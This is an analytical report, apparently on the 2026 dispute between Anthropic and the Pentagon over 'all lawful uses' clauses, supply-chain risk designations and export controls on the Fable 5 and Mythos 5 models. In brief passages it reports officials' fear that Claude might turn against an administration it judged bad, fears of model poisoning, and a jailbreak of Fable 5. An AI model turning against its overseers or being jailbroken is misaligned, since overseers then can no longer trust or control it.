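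Anthropic wasn't the only company to face this demand. Defense One (2026) reports that a Pentagon strategy from January gave Michael's office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had agreed. This is good evidence that the Pentagon was setting terms for all its suppliers, which a large customer may do. It doesn't justify what officials did to Anthropic after it refused.

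The appeal to democracy works best where Congress has made a choice. According to The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), the talks broke down over a clause that barred the Pentagon from using Claude to analyse commercial data collected in bulk. Such data can show where people have been and what they do online, but the law often doesn't count buying it as surveillance. Congress wrote the relevant laws when agencies had too few analysts to study everyone this way, and AI removes that limit. Amodei agrees that Congress should settle the matter, and wanted to keep the restriction until it does. Without a new law, an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the choice to the executive branch, which answers to voters but is also the customer that wants to use the model.

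But the Pentagon doesn't need to win this argument to take its business elsewhere, because a customer can turn down even reasonable terms.

### When a supplier becomes a risk

It is harder to say whether a supplier's conditions make it dangerous to rely on. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank founded by veterans of Trump's first administration, thinks they do, and it filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington appeals court. In *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, O'Neill (2026) argued in April that once a company becomes closely involved in national-security operations, the government may treat uncertainty about the company's cooperation as a supply-chain concern.

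In August, after Lin struck down one of the designations, AFPI's Joel Thayer returned to this in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). Thayer accepted her point that officials can't end judicial review by invoking national security, and also accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in Thayer's view, a company can't expect to be "embedded in military systems while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". This arrangement is a risk even if the company intends no sabotage, because a commander who has planned an operation around a model needs to know that it will work that night.

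Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, develop the same worry without taking a side on Anthropic's treatment. They define decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of an AI-supported decision, from which version of a model it uses and what the model will refuse to do, through to the final approval of any action. A supplier can weaken that control in five ways:

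- It can build its own restrictions into the model or the terms of service.
- It can update the model and change how it behaves.
- It can threaten to withdraw access, which gives it bargaining power even if it never does so.
- It can keep information that the military needs to work out why a model refused a request.
- It can become so familiar that military staff gradually adjust their own expectations to what its model will do.

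Wei and Shu want the military to own the software that assigns tasks, enforces rules and records decisions, so that it can replace any model the software uses. They propose testing whether each system's mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. Their paper contains no experiments and promotes a design whose details they keep secret. But the test is useful, and a military that relied entirely on OpenAI would also fail it. Replacing a supplier that refuses with one that agrees leaves the military just as dependent. If the military could switch models easily, a supplier's veto would matter much less, and the case for punishing a supplier that claimed one would be much weaker.

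People close to the dispute disagree about how much risk Anthropic posed. Officials alleged that the company had threatened to pull Claude during active operations. Dean Ball, in an interview published by the Hoover Institution (2026), doubted this and wanted to see whether government lawyers would repeat it under oath. Michael also feared that a rogue developer could "poison the model", according to Fortune (2026), but a rogue employee could do that at any supplier. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told DefenseScoop that nothing in how officials had presented the dispute suggested a real security concern. She hoped Anthropic had asked how the military used Claude because the technology fails unpredictably, and didn't think the question should upset anyone.

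The Pentagon's other choices also fit poorly with a principled objection to vetoes. OpenAI said publicly that it would rely on technical safeguards, under which its model could refuse requests for domestic mass surveillance. If a supplier's veto is the danger, a model that can refuse mid-task seems at least as worrying as a contract clause. Ball suspected that grudges and a loss of trust might explain the difference. The National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, kept its own contract with Anthropic and reportedly honoured the company's limits, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

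### Cancelling the contract and leaving the company alone

Ball accepts most of the Pentagon's principle but rejects what it did to Anthropic. He doesn't think Amodei should decide when autonomous weapons are ready for use. In his essay in Hyperdimensional, he compares two limits a manufacturer might place on a fighter jet. The manufacturer can reasonably say that it hasn't certified the jet above a certain altitude, but forbidding the air force to fly there would be odd. Anthropic's limits looked to him more like the second kind, and he thinks the military should probably reject such terms.

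Ball also thinks the Pentagon exaggerated how unusual Anthropic's two limits were. The Washington Times article claims that radar, jet engines and GPS all came without a corporate veto. Ball points out that defense contracts often restrict use, for example by naming countries where the military can't use a communications system. The Trump administration itself accepted both of Anthropic's limits when it expanded the contract in July 2025.

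Ball's remedy was to cancel the contract and say publicly why. The military would still depend on Claude if a contractor such as Palantir did, so Ball also proposed a procurement rule for classified work that would stop contractors from imposing such limits or accepting them from their own suppliers. He called these measures the least restrictive means of getting what the Pentagon wanted. Similarly, the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the Pentagon can use Section 3252 only when "less intrusive measures" aren't reasonably available.

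In June, three months after the designation, Trump adopted something close to Ball's remedy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts and subcontracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct against the policy, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes this to cover any AI company that wants to limit how the government uses its products. The wording may not reach that far, because a contract clause forbidding a use doesn't obviously give the supplier any power to disable the system. Ball's rule would have applied to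 contract terms, so a company could comply by changing them, whereas officials applying Trump's memorandum have to judge a company's past conduct.

Ball thinks the government may withhold its business from the company but should not try to destroy it. His first reason is property, since a business is not free to decline the government's terms if the government can ruin it for declining. His second reason is speech, because training a model means choosing what values it will act on, which Ball considers a political act. He therefore accepts that the government may keep a model out of its systems if it distrusts those values, but he thinks a government that destroys the developer is deciding which political views may exist.

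Ball also faults Anthropic. He thinks that if the two limits mattered so much, the company should have stayed out of classified work until Congress wrote them into law. AFPI would have little basis to object, since Thayer grants that a company may decline the government's business.

Others who agree on little else hold similar views. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning institute, cites Ball's point that cancellation would reduce Anthropic's revenue and prestige but not destroy the company, and warns that the other threats could be fatal. *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem*, from the free-market R Street Institute, calls it unprecedented to designate a domestic company in apparent retaliation for a failed negotiation. In *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, written for the institute where Ball then worked, Hwang and Roland (2026) granted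 that Congress had given the Pentagon substantial power over supply-chain risks but still asked the court to suspend the designation. Ball announced in June that he was joining OpenAI, which gains when the government drops Anthropic, but he had taken this view three months earlier.

Ball has also argued that this sort of treatment didn't begin with Trump. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of a March interview, he cited roughly 12 to 20 investigations and regulatory actions against Elon Musk's companies under President Biden. The summary doesn't identify any of them, and it isn't a reliable record of what Ball said, because it wrongly attributes the threat against Anthropic to the Biden administration.

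Federal agencies did take action against Musk's companies. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people granted asylum. The same year the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that it would deny about $885 million in subsidies to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, and a Republican commissioner, Brendan Carr, called the denial part of a pattern of harassment. But Musk's companies make cars, rockets and satellites, all of which federal agencies regulate closely, so even a dozen open cases wouldn't show that officials were punishing him. Proving that would require evidence that they treated comparable companies more gently, or that they acted because of something Musk had said.

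### Five responses to the same refusal

Suppose a supplier turns down an "all lawful uses" clause, and officials consider five responses, each of which goes further than the last.

Officials could let the contract run out. Everyone discussed here accepts this, because the government has no duty to buy. If the contract still has time left, they can end it "for convenience", meaning they no longer want the product. Trump's memorandum also mentions ending contracts "for default", meaning the supplier broke its obligations. Ending a contract for default would be unfair to a supplier that had only kept to the agreed terms, and it could count against that supplier when it bids for other work.

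Next, officials could bar the model from weapons systems. The operational argument is strongest here, since a model that stops working during an attack can get people killed. A bar limited to fully autonomous weapons would give Anthropic what it had asked for, which was to keep Claude out of them. Ball and AFPI would both let the Pentagon extend the bar to contractors' military work. That could still be expensive for the supplier. Ball wondered whether Microsoft would have become the company it is if the Pentagon had kept Windows out of all military contracts in the early 1990s. So even on Ball's view, the size of the loss can't determine whether a response is permissible.

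Barring the model from every agency is harder to defend on operational grounds, because a civilian office can finish a memo without it with little harm. Ball would still allow the ban, and calls "We want you nowhere in our systems" a perfectly fine position. But the government, unlike a private firm, can't drop a supplier because it dislikes the chief executive's politics. A company that suspects this motive can bring a First Amendment retaliation claim, which alleges that the government punished someone because of protected speech. Ball observed that senior officials who discussed the designation almost always mentioned that Anthropic was liberal. His position therefore seems too broad unless officials can show that they distrust the model and aren't simply punishing its maker's opinions. Lin blocked the ban that Trump ordered.

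The fourth response is to order contractors to end all dealings with the supplier, as Hegseth announced in February. Ball doesn't defend this one. In a public comment quoted in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026), he said that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to divest from Anthropic if Hegseth got his way, and called this "attempted corporate murder". The Pentagon's own principle doesn't cover the order either, because selling Anthropic a chip doesn't put Claude into a military system. Thayer's August statement defends the designation but doesn't mention the order.

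The best argument for going this far came from Trump officials who spoke to Ezra Klein, the New York Times interviewer. They worried that Claude, running at companies such as Amazon or Palantir whose computers connect to the government's, might turn against an administration it judged to be bad. That worry would justify keeping Claude off the connected systems, but not stopping Amazon from renting other servers to Anthropic. Officials can also seek the same result without an order. Anthropic alleges that they phoned its customers and urged them to leave.

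Finally, officials could withhold a licence that has nothing to do with the contract. Neither the Pentagon's reasoning nor AFPI's supports this, since the government isn't buying anything and denying the licence doesn't make the military less dependent on the supplier. Officials may have a separate security reason to deny it, but then they should also deny it to a company that had signed the clause.

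Outsiders can find it hard to tell which reason the government acted on. Ball criticised the June export controls on Anthropic's models because they confirmed foreign governments' fear that Americans would switch off AI models when angry. But he thought the controls came from a mix of real security concern, poor understanding of the technology and politics, rather than spite alone. When motives are this mixed, a company would struggle to prove that its refusal was the reason.

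## Federal contracts and supply-chain exclusion

AI companies sell to the federal government by several routes, so a company that loses one may keep another. An agency can sign an agreement with the developer or rent the model from a cloud provider. It can also buy a contractor's product that contains the model, which makes the developer a subcontractor. Contractors' staff use AI too, for instance to write the code in a product that an agency later buys, and the agency may never know.

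Claude reached the government by all of these routes. The fullest public account is in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, on platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. Anthropic hands over a finished model, and the Pentagon and the cloud provider test it before approving it for use. After that, Anthropic can't see what users ask, change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's limits on military use are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing.

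Suppliers need official approval to do sensitive work. The agency that vets defense contractors investigated Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. Cloud services need a separate authorisation under the FedRAMP programme. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for civilian agencies, cleared Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms when officials granted both approvals.

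The sums involved were modest. Anthropic's July 2025 contract allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $200 million over two years, and Google, OpenAI and xAI signed agreements with the same ceiling that summer. None of the four was guaranteed the full amount. The civilian deals brought in almost nothing. In August 2025 GSA arranged for all three branches of government to use Claude for $1. OpenAI charged the same, while Google charged 47 cents an agency and xAI 42 cents. The companies were presumably hoping that civil servants would get used to their products and pay for them later. A company that loses such a deal gives up possible future sales but hardly any present income.

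### The ordinary ways to end a contract

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeals court in April, lists the tools agencies normally use in disputes with suppliers. An agency can end a contract for convenience or because of a breach, order the company to stop work, or change the terms within the contract's general scope. If the company is a subcontractor, the agency can negotiate its removal with the prime contractor, which holds the main contract. The agency can also reject a bidder it doesn't consider "responsible", including on grounds of integrity or business ethics.

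Debarment, the harshest of the ordinary tools, bans a company from federal contracts. An agency must first notify the company and let it respond, and the rules don't allow debarment as a punishment. As Lin noted, contractors also generally can't give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000. That rule exempts commercial products sold off the shelf, which might include an ordinary subscription to Claude. The Pentagon therefore had some reason to doubt that these tools would remove Claude from all its contractors' work, although Michael didn't mention this problem in his memo justifying the designation.

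Anthropic has never disputed that the Pentagon may use these tools. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### Two laws against risky suppliers

The Pentagon instead used two laws that Congress had passed to keep spies and saboteurs out of government systems. Congress enacted the first, now Section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It passed the second, the Supply Chain Security Act, in 2018, with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE in mind. According to Anthropic, the government had never publicly used Section 4713, the part of that act at issue here, and had used the rest of the act only once, against a Swiss company with ties to Russia.

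The table below compares the two laws, based on Section 3252 of the U.S. Code (*Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*) and 41 U.S.C. § 4713.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act, § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
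| Conduct that counts | Sabotaging or otherwise subverting a system, or maliciously adding an unwanted function | Sabotaging or "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or extracting data |
| Systems covered | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, military command or weapons | Information technology of almost any kind, including cloud services |
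| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
| Steps inside the government | Consultation with procurement officials, then notice to Congress | Joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, then notice to Congress |
| Notice to the company | None required in advance | Notice and 30 days to reply, which the agency head can postpone in an urgent case |
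| Reach over contractors | Can keep a supplier out of subcontracts for national security systems | Can keep a supplier out of subcontracts for the technology it covers |

The definition of supply-chain risk matters most to a company that refuses a government demand. Michael argued that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on restrictive terms, and that this alone met the definition in Section 3252. Lin rejected the argument because she read the law as aimed at hidden acts, such as planting malicious code, not at a supplier that argues openly about its contract.

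The Washington appeals court read the 2018 act much more broadly. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. Anthropic could therefore be a supply-chain risk because of "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, objected that a contractor would then count as a risk whenever it was willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon thought unreasonable. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern.

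If the majority's reading stands, officials can exclude a company for its refusal without suspecting it of sabotage. A company may not be able to avoid exclusion by showing that it has no technical way to enforce its limits, since Anthropic made that argument to the appeals court and lost.

The two laws also differ in how much a company learns before it loses business. Under § 4713, it should normally see the information behind the recommendation and have a month to answer. Section 3252 gives it no such right. The defense secretary can keep the reasons secret, and in that case the company can't challenge the exclusion through a bid protest, the usual way to contest a procurement decision. Officials put their whole record about Anthropic on the public docket, but another company might see much less of the case against it.

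Congress made section 3252 easier to use in December 2024. Until then, the secretary needed a joint recommendation from two senior officials, based on a risk assessment by the undersecretary for intelligence. Congress replaced this requirement with a duty to consult. The Pentagon's own regulations still required the older steps in 2026, and Lin held that the department had violated those regulations. The 2018 act puts more limits on agencies: the agency head must review each exclusion every year, and the power to impose one expires at the end of 2033.

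Both laws apply only to government procurement. An official can exclude a supplier from certain government purchases or tell a contractor to leave that supplier out of a government contract, but can't forbid the contractor from dealing with the supplier in its private business. The Pentagon's regulations under Section 3252 don't even cover equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its government work.

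The defense secretary can't use either law to make other agencies stop buying from a company. Under the 2018 act, an interagency council can start a separate process that leads to exclusion across the government. Neither law lets officials force an excluded company to keep supplying them.

### From two limits to an ultimatum

The dispute began in September 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and accept an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic agreed to give up most of the remaining limits, but kept its limits on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

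Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft wording from early December to early March. Amodei argued partly on technical grounds, writing that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to fight without human control and that it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Lin describes these private exchanges as respectful throughout.

On 9 January 2026, while these talks were under way, Hegseth issued his memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in AI contracts. The requirement appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The memorandum left Michael less room to compromise, since any exception for Anthropic would have gone against the secretary's written instruction.

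The argument soon became public. Amodei published an essay in January that called for firm limits on how democracies use AI, and he discussed the subject in a New York Times interview on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon wouldn't "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars".

Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. According to the undisputed account of Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He said nothing about the models being insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other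 agency. He also threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act. Amodei answered publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted.

This sequence makes it hard to see the designation as a response to a newly discovered danger. Hegseth offered to drop it if Anthropic signed, but signing would not have made Claude more secure. The Pentagon's best defence is that the contract terms themselves were the danger, and the appeals court accepted roughly that argument.

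### The posts of 27 February and the findings that followed

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology and that the government would never do business with the company again. But he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase the technology out. He wrote that if Anthropic was unhelpful during that time, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

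A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that military contractors could not do business with it. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

Civilian agencies began to act the same day. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its platform for giving agencies access to AI. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). On Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on Monday that his department was dropping Anthropic, and the agency that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile issued stop-work orders. The Department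 of Homeland Security planned to block Anthropic's tools with its firewall.

These agencies were following Trump's post. The supply-chain findings came later and covered only the Pentagon's purchases. Lin later counted eight civilian agencies that had issued final orders to stop using Anthropic's products. A president can therefore cut off a company's federal sales in days, without a statute or a formal finding, as long as agencies comply and no court intervenes.

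The Pentagon produced its justification after Hegseth had announced the decision. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, one working day after Hegseth's post. Two other officials made the joint recommendation and Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. Anthropic received letters about them the next day. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had identified any supply-chain risk from Anthropic before 2 March.

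Michael warned in the memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government's lawyers later dropped this claim, because Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. They argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version, though the Pentagon decides when to install one. The remaining argument was a loss of trust, which Michael had blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

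Officials also skipped several required steps. The regulations call for a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic. His office said it had taken over such assessments for AI. Hegseth's letters to Congress didn't discuss any less intrusive measure, though Section 3252 requires them to. He declared an urgent national-security interest to avoid giving Anthropic 30 days to reply under the 2018 act. Anthropic argued that this made little sense when he was keeping Claude in military use for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here."

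The removal order went to Pentagon leaders on 5 March, according to Lin, or on 6 March, according to Anthropic. It gave them 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all the department's systems and networks and from its lists of approved products. It also applied to defense contractors and required officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts.

Accounts differ on whether the Pentagon cancelled the $200 million agreement. Anthropic told the appeals court in April that the Pentagon had, and *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a case summary from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, also reports that the department cancelled its contracts with the company. But the government's lawyers later argued before Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts were still in place. She said they were in place because of her injunction of 26 March, which had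 suspended Trump's ban, the order to contractors and the designation under Section 3252. On 8 April, the appeals court refused to suspend the other designation, which therefore remained in force and, MeriTalk reported, kept contractors from using Anthropic's models in their defense work.

### The order to contractors

Hegseth's order to contractors reached far beyond Anthropic's federal sales. A supply-chain exclusion costs the company its own sales to the Pentagon and its revenue from contractors' use of Claude in department work, but contractors can still use Claude for other customers. Government lawyers described the § 4713 designation the same way, saying that it stopped contractors from using Anthropic's products "while working on Department contracts".

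The order of 27 February had no such limit. It barred any company doing business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", including sales to Anthropic. A shipping firm that carried some military freight couldn't have used Claude to answer emails from its civilian customers. Lin called this a secondary boycott, because it put pressure on Anthropic through companies that had no part in the dispute.

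In court, the government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised the order, and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth couldn't have meant what he wrote. But Hegseth never withdrew it. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer wouldn't agree to an injunction against the order and said that the Pentagon "will take action as needed".

An order without legal force can still work because the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors. Lin pointed out that officials could enforce this one by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. Several law firms advised clients with Pentagon contracts to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Trade associations told the court that their members didn't know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

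Lin suspended the order after about four weeks, so nobody found out how many contractors would have obeyed it. The largest contractors would have had the most to lose whether they obeyed or refused, and the Pentagon could hardly have replaced them all. A small contractor that depended on military work could have switched to another AI model within weeks, so it would have had little reason to risk refusing.

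### Amazon and the JEDI contract

During Trump's first term, Amazon accused him of turning the Pentagon against it. In October 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud-computing contract called JEDI (Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure), worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which many people in the industry had expected Amazon to win. Trump had often attacked Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who also owned The Washington Post, and had said in July that he would look into complaints about the contract. Amazon sued in November, arguing that the president's hostility had led officials to make a series of errors in Microsoft's favour.

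A judge halted work on the contract in February 2020, but on the much narrower ground that the Pentagon had probably misjudged part of Microsoft's pricing. The Pentagon reviewed the bids again and still chose Microsoft. Its inspector general found that the White House had not pressured the officials who picked the winner. But he couldn't fully establish what contact the White House had with more senior officials, because it claimed a privilege over its communications and some witnesses didn't answer his questions.

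In April 2021 the judge let Amazon pursue its bias claim. The Pentagon, by then under President Biden, cancelled the contract in July, saying it no longer met the department's needs. No court ever decided whether Trump had cost Amazon the contract.

Any political motive behind the JEDI award would have been hard for Amazon to prove, because officials had recorded technical reasons for each choice they made. Anthropic had far better evidence, because Trump and Hegseth published their reasons. An official who wants to punish a company is more likely to win in court by recording technical reasons, as the JEDI officials did, whether or not that award was improper.

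Amazon could wait because its cloud business was growing quickly without JEDI. In December 2022 the Pentagon split a replacement contract, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Under Hegseth's order, Amazon, Google and Microsoft could have lost their shares for continuing to supply Anthropic.

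## Export controls on chips, overseas data centers and AI models

Unlike the procurement laws, export law also covers private sales, which matter far more to a company like Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its two most powerful models less than five hours after receiving an order under export law.

### How officials decide on a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency in the Commerce Department, licenses exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its rules cover goods, software and technical know-how with both civilian and military uses. A seller checks whether its product is on BIS's control list, and then whether the destination, customer or intended use requires a licence. Most American exports don't need one, but advanced AI chips do if they are going to China or many other countries.

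The seller applies online for a licence and says what it is sending, to whom and for what purpose. BIS can pass the application to the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the case moves up through a series of committees and can reach the president. The Pentagon may therefore advise on a licence application from a company that has refused one of its demands.

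Under an executive order from 1995, the whole licensing process should take no more than 90 days. But that doesn't include time officials spend on steps such as checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government, and a missed deadline doesn't count as approval. The seller can't ship without the licence, so never answering harms the seller as much as a refusal, and the official doesn't have to give a reason. Delay is especially harmful for AI chips because a better generation usually follows within a year or two.

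The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. This "deemed export" rule covers researchers on work visas but not permanent residents.

An is-informed letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that a new rule normally needs. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce keeps the letters confidential and often follows them with a broader public restriction.

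### Licences for a share of the revenue

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within earlier export limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and supply orders it could no longer use. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for licences. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

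The deal was legally doubtful, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. But neither company had much reason to challenge an arrangement that let it sell chips to China. The deal brought in little money, partly because the authorities there discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. The next month BIS changed its policy to consider applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming that it should refuse them. The government would collect its share through a 25% duty on advanced chips that Trump imposed that January, which would apply because the chips would pass through the United States for testing on their way to China. By late February 2026 Nvidia had approval for small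 quantities of H200s but no revenue from them.

The deal with Nvidia and AMD shows that officials will trade a national-security licence for something unrelated to security, in this case a share of revenue. They could presumably also trade one for a contract clause. The deal wasn't punishment, since neither company had refused any demand about how customers could use its chips.

### Data centers abroad

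An AI company that builds or rents data centers abroad may need licences too, though its chip supplier or local partner often applies for them. Chips for the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have needed licences since 2023. In May 2025 Trump announced an agreement with the Emirates on a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi. OpenAI planned to use one gigawatt of the campus's capacity through Stargate UAE, a project that the Emirati company G42 would build.

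The agreement didn't include the licences, which took months longer. Officials reportedly tied the early ones to Emirati investment in the United States. Microsoft got a licence in September for its own data centers in the UAE. In November the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

OpenAI depends on export licensing decisions, though it may not be the applicant. Officials could slow its expansion in the Gulf by leaving a partner's application unanswered, and OpenAI would have no written denial to show a judge. Nothing public suggests that officials have used a Gulf licence to punish an AI company for refusing the government.

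A rule from November 2026 gives officials more such decisions to make. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as closing a gap that lets a company rent time in another country on advanced American chips it can't import. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule restricts shipments to data centers in countries under American arms embargoes. It also requires new licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a higher risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with sales under way have 90 days to get a licence.

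Diversion is a real concern. Johnson cites reports that Nvidia made $12 billion in deals with the Chinese company Megaspeed, and some of the chips may have ended up in China. But a company that wants computing capacity in Malaysia or Brazil may now have to wait for an official's approval, whatever its record. The department can also be lenient. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, which oversees the department, accused Lutnick of not enforcing existing controls, according to the committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026).

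### Amazon's warning and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was only for members of Project Glasswing, a programme that lets trusted organisations use the model to find and fix weaknesses in software.

Anthropic and the administration were already arguing about who belonged in that programme. The fullest account is by Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, who draw partly on a Washington Post report. Officials had approved a list of 111 new organisations with access to an earlier version of Mythos, and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic cut off its access when the government asked. The National Security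 Agency was nonetheless pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. (Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that the Post's sources were anonymous and that its owner, Jeff Bezos, is also Amazon's executive chairman.)

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way past the model's safeguards, for Fable 5, and its researchers told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model, including those from other companies. At least five more companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White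 House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said it was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Officials also complained that they had been told Amodei was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was any retreat and said the company's executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, as Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports.

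Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". That night, Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it disagreed but would comply. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

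Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences, but the system is meant for sellers who can name their customers and say what each will do with the product. Anthropic was offering Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so a worldwide licence requirement worked as a ban.

### The government's security reason

Officials had good grounds for concern about these models. Anthropic had held back the first version of Mythos in April because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than any other model and almost all human experts. If ordinary users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, foreign spies could too. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk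 of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown doubts much of the order's legal basis, but accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that public evidence supported this fear.

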